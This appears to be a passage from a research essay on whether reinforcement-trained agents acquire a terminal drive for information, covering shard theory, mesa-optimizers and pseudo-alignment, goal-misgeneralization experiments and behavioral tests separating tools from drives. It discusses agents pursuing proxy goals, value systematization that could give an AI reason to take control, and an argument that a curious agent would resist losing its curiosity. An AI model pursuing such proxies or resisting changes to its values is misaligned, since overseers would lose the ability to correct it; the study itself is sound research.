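Suppose the designer freezes the trained two-door agent, with V at 1, L at 0.9 and guessing at 0.5, then moves it to the room with empty doors. In the table, L became negative after seven looks. The frozen agent's L stays at 0.9, so the agent keeps looking and loses 0.1 each time. After 1,000 rounds it has lost 100, while guessing would have lost nothing. The mistaken tool differed from a terminal drive because experience would eventually correct it, but the frozen agent no longer learns from experience.

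The remaining difference is what the value is attached to. If someone bricks up the window and leaves a periscope, an agent that values knowing where the token is would use the periscope, while an agent that values standing at windows would ignore it. The second agent's looking is better described as a habit. But a frozen, learned value for being informed meets the definition of a terminal drive if the agent can work out new ways to become informed. Its origin as a secondary reward doesn't affect what the agent will do.

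An agent with frozen weights can still change its behavior if it keeps a record of earlier rounds, as Rentschler and Roberts's agents did. After ten empty rooms in a row, it could stop looking, but whether it does depends on its training. If looking sometimes failed during training, the agent could be rewarded for learning when to give up. If looking always worked, training never rewarded giving up, and the agent may keep looking even after ten empty rooms.

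Even when such an agent stops, the change lasts only as long as the record in its memory. If the operator clears that memory and starts a new session, the agent returns to the window because its weights have not changed. It can repeat the same extinction thousands of times without losing the underlying tendency. This is the ordinary situation for language models, which usually run with fixed weights in many separate sessions.

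Many training methods also discard the value function at the end and keep only the policy, so there is no longer a stored number for "having looked" to examine. Any effect of that value that remains is in the tendencies it helped create in the policy.

### Shard theory

Shard theory is an attempt to explain how reinforcement produces such tendencies. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), credits the theory to Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. They propose that human values are shards, which are influences on decision-making that reinforcement creates and particular contexts activate. In CHAI's example, someone's reward system responds to a friend's smile. The brain assigns credit to the preceding thoughts, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke, and makes them more likely in similar situations. After many such events, the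 person has a lasting tendency to seek the friend's company.

The theory is related to Turner's argument about artificial agents, noted in *Two notions of a goal*, that reward is not the optimization target. His argument mainly concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly so that rewarded actions become more likely. Reward changes such an agent whether or not the agent reasons about reward. When a robot receives reward for putting trash in a can, its network has probably just been processing the trash and the can, so the reward strengthens those computations.

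Turner argues that selection for reward is equally strong selection for anything that always accompanies reward, so the fact that training selects the policies that earn the most reward doesn't show that it selects policies that aim at reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching red objects as much as it favors earning reward. Similarly, no agent in the two-door room can average more than 0.5 without finding out where the token is, so selection for high reward there is also selection for finding out.

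This removes one reason to think prediction must stay a tool, but it doesn't give us a reason to expect a drive to predict. Picking up the token and opening the right door accompany reward as reliably as prediction does. Which of these an agent comes to pursue depends on what its network can already represent and what is easiest to strengthen.

Turner later acknowledged that pretrained language models complicate his argument. He had assumed that an agent early in its training has no concept of reward, so it has no thoughts about reward for reinforcement to strengthen. But a language model has been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Similarly, a model pretrained on detective stories and laboratory reports starts reinforcement learning with a general concept of investigation, which that training could strengthen directly.

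### How a shard for reducing uncertainty could form

A hypothetical agent trains in ten kinds of room. Each has a hidden token and a different way to reveal it, such as a window, a lid to lift or a switch that lights the room. The agent gets reward only for the token.

To form a general shard, the network must represent something like "the token's location is still unknown." Policies with a memory typically don't represent this, as Murphy observed, so such a network will probably learn ten separate responses instead.

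If the network does represent the general condition of not knowing and then finding out, every success strengthens both that condition and the particular cue. After 1,000 successes spread evenly over the rooms, each cue has been strengthened 100 times and the general condition 1,000 times. Varied training therefore favors the general rule, but training with a single window doesn't, because the window and the uncertainty always occur together and credit can go to either.

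The tendency then has to affect planning. If an agent compares possible plans, reinforcement could strengthen a preference for any plan that the agent expects to reveal the token's location. That agent could use the periscope in an eleventh room that has nothing else, while an agent that had only learned to approach windows, lids and switches might do nothing there.

Such a shard could sustain itself by making the agent look more often. Most looks lead to reward, and each reward strengthens the shard. Large rewards soon after a discovery would speed this up, while frequent useless looks that lower reward would slow it down.

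Other shards could also stop a shard for reducing uncertainty early in its growth. In *peligrietzer's shortform*, a series of notes on an online forum, peligrietzer imagines someone who tries ketamine before studying mathematics and finds it highly rewarding. The experience creates a weak new shard, but the person also learns that the practice has consequences that older, stronger shards oppose, so the new shard has no power. Looking for the token faces no such opposition in training, because a shard for getting tokens favors the same plans. A shard for reducing uncertainty could therefore grow strong before the two conflict.

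The finished shard would be active in situations like those that formed it, where the agent faces a choice without knowing something relevant to it. The agent might show no interest in clouds or flickering lamps, but it would still look in the changed room because the token is hidden and there are doors to choose between, even though the choice no longer matters.

All of this describes what credit assignment could do. Shard theory has no equation for how strong a shard becomes or how widely it activates, so we can't use it to predict *w* for a given agent. The human evidence is also disputed. Pope and Turner assume that most of the brain's circuits start out roughly random and learn from crude inborn rewards, while critics point out that many traits are partly heritable. This dispute matters less for artificial networks, whose weights usually start out random.

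### Would the shard be a drive, and would it last?

A tendency that appears only in familiar contexts can be a flexible pursuit of a goal rather than a habit. A person may care about chess only in the evenings and still search the whole house for a missing piece. Likewise, the agent that uses the periscope is pursuing knowledge flexibly, even if it does so only near doors. But finding a shard doesn't settle whether an agent has a drive, because Pope and Turner's definition is broad enough to cover reflexes as well as plans. Someone's taste for candy, for example, could include both salivating at the word "candy" and making a plan to get some. Researchers can test for flexibility by making the result of a look worthless and seeing whether the response changes, although a drive for information would persist through some versions of that test.

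Continued training is a more serious threat, because it weakens any shard that regularly loses reward. A shard can delay this by influencing what the agent experiences, as in the changed room, where an agent that never guessed kept looking. But most training methods add some randomness to an agent's choices, and over millions of rounds even rare guesses add up. A shard is therefore most likely to last where it rarely loses reward, or where training ends before the environment changes.

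A capable agent might also lose the drive by reasoning. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories and then wants it less, without eating it first. An agent could similarly work out that the token's location no longer affects its reward and lose interest in the window. Agents that plan by estimating future reward seem especially likely to do this, and Turner's argument applies less well to them than to agents that make no such estimate.

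But thinking about a motive changes it only if the agent judges the motive by some other standard, such as health for the person with the donut. An agent whose decisions depend entirely on expected reward would now judge looking a waste, but one whose decisions depend on several shards would judge the plan to stop looking by all of them, including the one for reducing uncertainty. People who learn that curiosity evolved because it helped their ancestors reproduce don't usually stop being curious. A strong desire for reward or tokens would still outweigh a weak shard whenever looking reduced either of them. When looking has almost no downside, the other shards would barely weigh against it, and the agent could understand exactly where its interest in the window came from and keep looking.

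## Mesa-objectives and curiosity that generalizes across tasks

An interest in knowledge that arises only near doors and windows has little effect elsewhere. It could affect behavior much more widely in a network that searches through possible plans and scores them by its own criterion, if that criterion came to include reducing uncertainty. Training on many different tasks might produce such a criterion, because finding things out helps with so many of them. However, the broader the interest, the more reward the agent tends to lose by pursuing it during training.

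### Networks that carry out their own search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

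Training is a search through possible settings of a network's weights. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and its criterion, such as total reward, the base objective. If training produces a network that also searches, that network is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* comes from the Greek for "below"), and the criterion it uses is its mesa-objective. Designers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, because training keeps whatever criterion led to actions that earned reward.

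A simple model explains why varied training might favor networks that search. Suppose that training has a budget of P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. It spends f(x) bits on building a network that can do *x* bits of search in any situation, and it divides the rest among N kinds of situation that each need a different response. Each situation then gets a total of

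(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. Let P be 1,000, and let each bit of search take 100 bits to build. With 10 kinds of situation, ready-made responses give each one 100 bits, while the largest affordable search gives it only 10. With 1,000 kinds, ready-made responses give each one a single bit, and search still gives 10.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those that existed then. The Sokoban networks that Taufeeque and colleagues later analyzed come fairly close to meeting the definition of a mesa-optimizer, because their path channels hold candidate routes and the strength of a route works like a score.

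### The search procedure and its objective

A search has a procedure, which generates plans and works out their consequences, and an objective, which scores them. A network can learn one without the other. For example, designers wrote MuZero's search procedure, but MuZero learned the estimates that score the results. The Sokoban networks learned both the procedure and the objective.

An interest in information could belong to a network's search for plans or to its objective. Suppose the network always starts its search with plans that begin with a look, because such plans usually turned out best in training. If its objective counts only tokens, it will still reject a useless look once it compares that look with opening a door right away. It might take the useless look if it runs out of time before it considers the better plan, but more time would correct the mistake. If the objective itself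 includes reducing uncertainty, more time only makes the network better at finding ways to look.

Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, the objective an ideal observer would infer from what a system does. The two can differ. Even a bottle cap has a trivial behavioral objective. Because a terminal drive is a tendency in behavior, it requires only a behavioral objective.

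### How "reduce uncertainty" could pass for the goal

A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective in training but not everywhere else. The objective of reducing uncertainty fits best under what Hubinger and colleagues call proxy alignment, in which a network optimizes a stand-in for the base objective.

In side-effect alignment, pursuing the proxy causes reward. For example, a cleaning robot might have the objective of sweeping dusty floors as often as possible. It cleans well in training, but later it might scatter the dust so that it can sweep again. In the two-door room, finding out where the token is helps the agent get it, but the agent still has to open a door. An agent that valued only knowledge would have no reason to do that after looking through the window, unless opening the door would tell it something new.

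In instrumental alignment, pursuing reward promotes the proxy. A robot that values having dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean floors as long as they are the easiest source of dust, but it may prefer the soil in a potted plant. A curious agent would behave similarly if each token let it into a new room. It would collect tokens reliably, but lose interest if somebody unlocked all the rooms. One action can also promote the proxy and reward separately, as when a switch lights up a room and unlocks its door.

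Another kind of pseudo-alignment depends on a network's mistakes or limits. An agent that values being certain might look through windows only because it hasn't discovered an easier way to become certain. If it later learned to jam the machine that hides a token before each round, it would always be certain that both doors were empty, but it would earn no reward.

The most plausible mesa-objective for the two-door agent combines some value for the token with a bonus *w* for resolving uncertainty. The same objective defined the terminal drive in the original example. The account of proxy alignment allows for this mixture, since a network can optimize a set of proxies together.

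### Why training might settle on a proxy

Training selects networks by their behavior, so it can't distinguish objectives that lead to the same behavior. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded when a lamp lights, which always happens ten seconds after the agent presses a button. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but an agent that values pressing the button and one that values the light would press the button equally often.

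A proxy can also save computation. A child who cared only about passing on its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Caring about pain directly takes much less computation. The proxy is useful only if its connection to the base objective is fairly stable, and it saves more computation as the environment becomes more complex.

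Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it tends to build parts that are useful on their own before parts that depend on others. A network that pursues a proxy must model how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the base objective through that proxy, it must also model how the proxy affects the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that networks might become competent at pursuing proxies first and only later, if at all, come to pursue the base objective.

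Reducing uncertainty has some features of a likely proxy. It leads to reward wherever the hidden fact matters, and it happens as soon as the agent looks, before the token arrives. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) lists rare reward combined with a frequent proxy among the conditions that favor the proxy. But a network can't value reducing its uncertainty unless it represents that uncertainty. A window is easier to represent, so an interest in windows could form earlier.

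### The argument from simplicity

An agent that trains on many tasks might come to value finding things out in general. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many tasks reward finding things out.
2. "Find out whenever you are uncertain" is a simpler rule than "find out when it bears on this task."
3. Training rarely includes situations where the two rules lead to different actions.
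4. Since training tends to produce simple rules, an agent may learn the broad one.

Many tasks reward finding things out, including diagnosing a fault, searching a building and playing poker. But these tasks also share other things, such as moving around and finishing what one has started. How common finding out is therefore doesn't explain why it, rather than one of these, would become a goal in itself.

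Whether the broad rule is simpler depends on what "simpler" means. If it means having a shorter description, the answer also depends on whether the network can plan. For a network that can't plan, the broad rule needs only a test for uncertainty, while the narrow rule also needs a test for relevance. But a network that already plans two steps ahead to get tokens will look through the window whenever that helps, without any rule about looking. For this network, the narrow rule adds nothing to the description, while the broad rule adds a term to the objective.

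Hubinger and colleagues expect that several pseudo-aligned networks will usually have shorter descriptions than any network that fully shares the base objective, because there are so many possible proxies. This makes training more likely to find some simple proxy. It doesn't make that proxy likely to be reducing uncertainty, which is only one of many candidates, including "go to the window".

If "simpler" instead means faster to apply, the broad rule is much simpler. Suppose there are ten doors and three clues, each with ten possible readings. To calculate exactly what the clues are worth, the agent has to consider 1,000 combinations of readings and compare ten doors for each, which makes 10,000 estimates. To tell whether it is uncertain, it needs only the ten probabilities for where the token is. A drive to reduce uncertainty is therefore more likely in a network that has little time to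 compute and can't store a good answer for each situation.

In practice, the outcome depends on which rule a particular network learns most easily, and verbal descriptions are a poor guide to this. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star. The description "go to the gem" is at least as short as "go to the yellow thing," but the network learned to follow color. Nobody has a comparable result for "find out whenever you are uncertain," so the premise remains a guess about how networks learn.

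### The broader the rule, the more often training contradicts it

Taken literally, the broad rule would work very badly in the two-door room. The agent doesn't know how many bricks are in the wall or how old the paint is. If each answer reduced its reward by 0.1, ten irrelevant questions would cancel the token's full value. Almost any room would therefore distinguish the two rules.

The premise that training rarely separates the two rules is more plausible for weaker versions of the broad rule. The agent might ask only about things it is about to act on, or only about things behind doors. These conditions reduce the waste but complicate the rule, which weakens the claim that it is simpler. Lowering the bonus *w* avoids this problem, since training barely acts against a weak drive. The argument therefore gives more support to a weak interest in everything than to a strong one.

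Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a more exact account of how often training must separate two goals. They use "goal misgeneralization" to mean that an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a proxy instead of the intended goal. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the proxy falls more than an amount C short of the best reward under the intended goal. In the other levels, every perfect policy for the proxy is also perfect for the intended goal.

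Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, with total reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose training stops at a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy within that margin is perfect for the proxy after training. If a share β of the later levels is distinguishing, that policy's average reward across the later levels falls more than βC short of the best.

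Useless looks can be more common than this, because each one reduces reward by only 0.1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average reward could produce an agent that looks in every episode, even when looking is useless in 10% of them.

The theorem shows that such a policy can satisfy training, but not that training will find it. Simplicity would have to make the difference by influencing which policies a network tends to learn, a question Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out.

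### Keys and chests

In the closest experimental case of a means turning into an end, the means was collecting keys rather than gaining knowledge. Koch and colleagues trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by walking over it, and opening a chest uses up a key. Opening a chest earns reward, but picking up a key does not. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

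In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it tried to collect the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and kept trying for the rest of the episode. Its average reward was much lower than in training. Getting stuck under the display also reduced its reward, so the drop doesn't measure how much the agent valued surplus keys.

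The agent never encountered a surplus key during training. There was always another chest, so "collect keys" and "collect the keys you need" led to the same actions. Even if surplus keys had sometimes appeared, the pressure to ignore them could have been weak. The discount factor was 0.999 per step, so a 50-step detour before the last chest would lower that chest's discounted value by only about 5%.

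Key collecting would be a side-effect proxy in Hubinger and colleagues' terms, since picking up keys led to open chests as long as chests were plentiful. But the experiment doesn't show that the agent was a mesa-optimizer. Koch and colleagues inferred the objective from the agent's behavior and did not assume that the network represents it.

A habit or a perceptual shortcut could explain the same behavior. The network had no memory and saw one frame at a time, so each move depended only on the current screen. It might have learned to move toward anything that looks like a key, or to take all the keys first and then open the chests. Its attempts to reach the keys shown in the display suggest that it was responding to the image of a key, because an agent that valued owning keys and understood the screen would have known it already owned those. But the agent may instead have valued keys and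 misunderstood the display.

An interest in knowledge would be harder to acquire by such a shortcut, because a key appears as a patch of color on the screen, while uncertainty depends on what the agent already knows.

### How much variety corrects the error

Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the keys-and-chests experiment in their own mazes. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. They also mixed levels like the test levels into training, at shares from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the agent misgeneralized until these made up about 10% of the training levels. The threshold was similar for a mouse that learned to go to the corner where the cheese usually was. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough to teach the mouse to follow the cheese instead of the dish.

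In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent has to reach a coin that is normally at the far right of each level. An agent trained only with coins there usually runs past a coin placed elsewhere and continues to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins spread over the last fifth of the level was enough to make an agent collect coins anywhere. So training doesn't always need to cover every later situation. But the required variety differs so much between these tasks that we can't use them to estimate how many useless windows it would take to prevent an interest in looking.

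Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a method that searches for levels with high regret, where an agent's reward falls furthest short of the best possible, and trains the agent on them. They prove that if an agent keeps its worst expected regret within ε of the lowest achievable, its average reward is within ε of the best on any mix of the available levels. The best version avoided misgeneralization at every positive share they tested, but it relied on an algorithm that computed the best possible reward for each level. When the method had to estimate that reward from the agent's own attempts, one version did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. The distinguishing levels had so few chests that the agent rarely did well enough by chance to show that a higher reward was possible.

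This method would work better against a drive that reduces reward a lot than against one that reduces it slightly. The agent trains more on a level where it loses 0.5 than on one where it loses 0.1 by taking a useless look. If ε were 0.1, an agent could also take one such look in every level and stay within the guarantee.

The proxies in these experiments are places and objects, and the agent can see the whole level in the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. The results support the general claim that training can leave an agent pursuing something that was only a means to success or a marker of it. Applying them to prediction also requires assuming that networks can overvalue knowledge as easily as objects like keys.

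### From many interests to one

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks curiosity is one of the likelier final goals for an artificial general intelligence. He reasons that an agent's final goals will probably relate to what training rewarded, which will probably include curiosity, gaining access to more tools and stockpiling resources. He calls these "convergent final goals" and notes that curiosity and success are close to final goals for many people. He finds other possible goals harder to reason about.

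In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes how an agent could systematize its narrow values by learning to represent them as special cases of a simpler, broader one. He considers this the most plausible way for an AI to acquire broad goals that its designers didn't intend and that give it a reason to take control.

An agent that values looking through windows, lifting lids and switching on lights might come to see these first as ways of finding the token, and then as ways of reducing uncertainty. That would turn several habits into a general drive. But all three are also examples of "doing what leads to the token," a description that is about as simple and also covers opening the right door. An agent that systematized its values around that description would go back to treating knowledge as a means.

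The outcome is less clear for an agent trained on thousands of tasks with different rewards, since no single object like the token connects them. Reducing uncertainty would be one of the few things that many tasks have in common. Another is succeeding at the current task, which again explains more of the agent's behavior. Curiosity has the best chance of becoming the broader value if the network can easily represent uncertainty but has trouble representing success across such different tasks. Ngo's account describes how curiosity could spread, but it doesn't determine which generalization an agent would adopt.

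### Working out when to be curious

*Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, an essay on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about superintelligence, argues instead that a capable agent doesn't need a drive to be curious. Any such agent needs to investigate things it doesn't understand, but it can do so by estimating the value of information. The essay considers this the most likely way for a superintelligence to do what curiosity does in people. *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, a forum essay, also distinguishes needing the benefits of curiosity from having the drive.

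Unforeseeable discoveries seem to be a problem for this view. Someone who notices an odd patch of dirt may dig there out of curiosity and find treasure, while an agent that sees no specific reason to dig would walk past. *If Anyone Builds It* answers that the agent could learn from experience how often investigating oddities is useful. If one odd patch in 200 hides something worth 50, digging is worth 0.25 on average, and the agent should dig whenever the effort reduces its reward by less than that. It can lower the estimate if odd patches stop containing anything.

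Like the argument from Good's theorem, this argument is about what a capable agent needs, not what training will produce. Training starts to shape a network long before the network can make such estimates, so a drive could form first. The essay acknowledges that language models might end up with instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values, as people did. It also describes a hypothetical AI that values memory-efficient code because such code once served another goal and gradient descent made the preference permanent. Curiosity could become permanent in the same way.

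The essay adds that an AI with a basic drive of curiosity might choose to replace it with a more efficient calculation. This is hard to reconcile with its example of an AI that values only titanium cubes. That AI would refuse to start valuing happiness because it foresees that the change would lead to fewer cubes. An agent that values knowledge should likewise object to losing its curiosity.

If the two-door agent has a bonus *w* of 0.2 and expects to make 100 useless looks, those looks will reduce its reward by 10 but are worth 20 by its own objective, so it would rather keep the bonus. The same holds for any value of *w*, because an agent that calculates correctly makes a useless look only when it gains by its own objective. The agent would have a reason to remove its curiosity if curiosity were an impulse that made it act against its objective, but not if curiosity were part of that objective.

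## Behavioral tests that separate a tool from a drive

The changed room, where either door leads to reward, identifies only agents that use prediction as a tool and know they no longer need it. To distinguish a drive to predict from a habit or a mistaken belief that prediction still helps earn reward, experimenters need further tests, which they can adapt from work with animals.

### Many rewards explain the same behavior

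Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent seems to pursue from its behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is best and found that it is large. In the two-door room, the set includes a reward of 1 for the token, with or without an extra 0.2 for locating it before opening a door. The set also includes a reward of 0 for everything, since every policy is then equally good.

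Some of this ambiguity never goes away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) attaches a number Φ, called a potential, to each situation and adds an extra reward for moving from situation s to situation s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell prove that shaping rewards of this form never change which policies are best. Suppose Φ is 0.2 when the agent knows where the token is and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The agent gains 0.2 when it looks and loses 0.2 when it opens a door, because that ends the round, so looking still earns 0.9 in total. In the changed room, the agent still opens a door at once. It is rewarded for becoming informed but never gives up other reward to become informed, so it has no drive in the behavioral sense.

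The bonus *w* is different because the agent keeps it after opening the door. Ng, Harada and Russell show that any other kind of added reward, except a rescaling of the original reward, can change the best policy in some environment. A drive can therefore affect behavior visibly if an experimenter finds the right environment.

Watching the agent learn doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner given these extra rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial value estimates are higher by the potential. An early preference for looking may therefore reflect the agent's initial estimates rather than a reward for information.

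Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit even infinite data equally well. More varied data can help. For example, an agent that chooses partly at random might have odds of looking of e^(d/τ), where *d* is how much more it values looking than opening a door at once and τ sets how random it is. In the original room, *d* is 0.4 for a tool and 0.6 for an agent with a drive of *w* = 0.2. With τ at 0.1, the agent with the drive skips the look about once in 400 rounds, and a tool with τ at 0.067 skips it about as often. But in the changed room, the same tool looks 18% of the time and the agent with the drive looks 73% of the time.

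*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves more generally that, for agents with this sort of randomness, behavior in sufficiently different environments identifies the reward up to a constant.

### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists separate goal-directed actions from habits by outcome devaluation, which means making the result of an action worthless. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the lever food and the other group an aversion to the free food. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it delivered nothing.

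Rats pressed a lever less after they developed an aversion to the food it had delivered. No food arrived during the test, so they couldn't have learned then that pressing led to something unpleasant. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food, which they wouldn't have done if pressing were purely a habit.

Long training can turn the same action into a habit. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of learning in brains and machines, reports that moderately trained rats press less once the reward is devalued, but extensively trained rats often keep pressing. The effect is less dependable in people. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) cite five failed attempts to create habits in healthy people by overtraining. So a billion steps of training doesn't by itself show that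 an agent's looking is a habit.

The position of an action in a sequence also matters. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session in which the sequence earned sugar water, half of the rats received an injection that made them ill. The other half received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. The next day, with no reward available, the first group performed the final action less often than the second group but the initial action just as often. In another experiment, rats cut back on the initial action only if they had tasted the sugar water again before the test.

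Looking through the window is also the first action in a sequence. An agent may keep looking after the token's location stops mattering because it hasn't yet updated its estimate of the value of looking. A good test must give the agent a chance to update that estimate.

### Four tests for the door agent

Suppose an experimenter freezes a trained door agent and runs each test on a fresh copy. The agent learned to read a sign during training, and the sign now shows that either door gives a reward of 1. The experimenter hides the rewards at first, much as Adams and Dickinson withheld the food.

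At the usual penalty of 0.1 for looking, only the well-informed tool opens a door at once. The experimenter then raises the penalty to 0.3. Looking is now worth 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9 to the agent with the drive, less than the 1 it gets from opening a door at once, so it stops looking. The mistaken tool still looks because it expects the window to add 0.5. The habit also keeps looking, since its behavior doesn't depend on the penalty.

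Next, the penalty returns to 0.1, and an unfamiliar window, such as a porthole in the ceiling, replaces the old one. The agent with the habit doesn't respond to the new window, while the agent with the mistaken tool and the agent with the drive both use it. In the last test, the old window returns, and the agent sees its rewards over many rounds and has a record of them in its memory. The experimenter closes a shutter over the window in half of these rounds, so the agent also learns how much reward it gets by guessing.

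| Test, with both doors paying | Tool | Mistaken tool | Habit | Drive (*w* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look costs 0.1 | Doesn't look | Looks | Looks | Looks |
| Look costs 0.3 | Doesn't look | Looks | Looks | Stops |
| Unfamiliar window, 0.1 | Doesn't look | Looks | Ignores it | Looks |
| Old window, 0.1, after experience | Doesn't look | Stops | Looks, at least for a while | Looks |

The tool agent never looks, and each of the other agents stops looking in a different test. This pattern depends on the numbers chosen, since an agent with a drive of 0.4 would keep looking even at the higher penalty. Varying the penalty and recording the highest one each agent will accept in order to look is more informative. Before the agents gain experience in the changed room, that limit is 0 for the tool agent, 0.2 for the drive agent and 0.5 for the mistaken tool agent, while the habit agent keeps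 looking however large the penalty is. After experience, the mistaken tool agent's limit falls toward 0 and the drive agent's stays at 0.2. An agent with both a drive and a mistaken belief would go from 0.7 to 0.2, so the limit after experience is the better measure of *w*.

The porthole test can fail in two ways. First, the agent may not understand that the porthole shows the token, in which case even a strong drive would go unnoticed. The experimenter can check this by giving another copy of the agent the porthole in the original room, where seeing the token still matters. Second, a habit may respond to anything that resembles a window, just as an agent trained on keys and chests tried to collect pictures of keys it already had. A periscope or a written note would then be a better substitute.

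Since some frozen agents don't learn from their records, the last test also needs a control. The experimenter could jam one of the doors and see whether the agent learns to avoid it. An agent that learns to avoid the jammed door but continues to look is much better evidence of a drive.

Schulz and Scheuber propose a similar experiment for language-model agents but have not run it. One copy would train briefly to give rewarded responses to cues, and an identical copy would train for much longer. The experimenter would then make an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and would test both copies without feedback. If only the longer-trained copy kept responding, that would be evidence of habit.

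### Finding out what the drive is for

An agent that passes these tests may want information, accurate predictions or a predictable world. Two well-known puzzles about curiosity help separate these aims.

One test is the noisy-TV problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues rewarded agents for errors in their own predictions and put a television in a maze. Changing the channel brought up a random image, so the agents kept making errors, and the television greatly slowed their progress toward the goal. Seeing which of 1,024 equally likely images appears resolves log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of uncertainty each time, compared with one bit for the window in the two-door room. An agent that values resolving any uncertainty would therefore prefer the television, while one that values learning lasting facts would leave once it understood that the images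 were random.

If brains try to minimize surprise, we might expect animals to settle in a dark, empty room where nothing happens. Friston, Thornton and Clark argue in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012) that animals expect the kind of world they are adapted to, so such a room would surprise them. An agent trained in busy rooms might likewise predict badly in an empty one at first, so a fair test gives it time to adjust.

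Some agents may want control over what happens, which is easy to mistake for an interest in prediction. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews empowerment, which measures how much an agent's action A determines the next situation S′:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

Here H is uncertainty in bits. If an agent picks evenly among four channels and the remote control works, the difference is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If the remote control brings up a channel at random, the difference is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. Empowerment is the largest difference an agent can reach by varying how often it chooses each action.

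Suppose the door agent can visit four places before it opens a door, and each visit slightly reduces its reward. The table shows where it would go under different aims.

| Aim | Random static | Dark, empty room | Machine with a learnable pattern | Screen with a working remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors | Stays | Leaves | Stays until it learns the pattern | Leaves once it knows the channels |
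| Learning lasting facts | Leaves once it knows the images are random | Leaves | Stays until it learns the pattern | Leaves once it knows the channels |
| Accurate predictions | Avoids it | Stays | Stays after learning the pattern | Stays after learning the channels |
| Control | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves if it can only watch | Stays |

An agent that wants a predictable world might also choose the dark room. The experimenter could distinguish it from an agent that wants accurate predictions by offering a timetable of every image the static screen will show, with a penalty of 0.02, and a switch that turns the screen off, with a penalty of 0.05. The timetable allows perfect forecasts without changing the screen, so an agent that wants accuracy should take it. An agent that wants a predictable world should use the switch if its drive is strong enough.

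Each visit needs to make the agent give up some reward, because watching static when it has no reward to lose would be no more evidence of a drive than the Sokoban agent's circling in levels it had already lost.

### Language models that search more than they need

Language-model agents often keep searching, calling tools or reasoning long after it stops helping. *From Search to Decision* (2026), a survey of how training shapes these agents, distinguishes recognizing uncertainty from judging whether a search is worth the effort. An agent that uses search as a tool should base its decision to search on the second judgment, while an agent with a drive for information could search whenever it was uncertain.

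*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) gives a rule for when one more tool call is worthwhile:

(V_next − V_now) / c ≥ λ

V_now is the expected value of answering now, V_next is its expected value after the call, *c* is the call's cost and λ is the weight on cost. Because the rule evaluates only one call at a time, an agent following it can stop too early when the answer needs two more pieces of information and neither helps alone.

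In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) let o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, search up to 19 times per question. Its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at about seven searches, but its costs kept rising. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased that accuracy only from 74.1% to 74.6% but nearly tripled the cost of each correct response. Across nine models, access to search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%.

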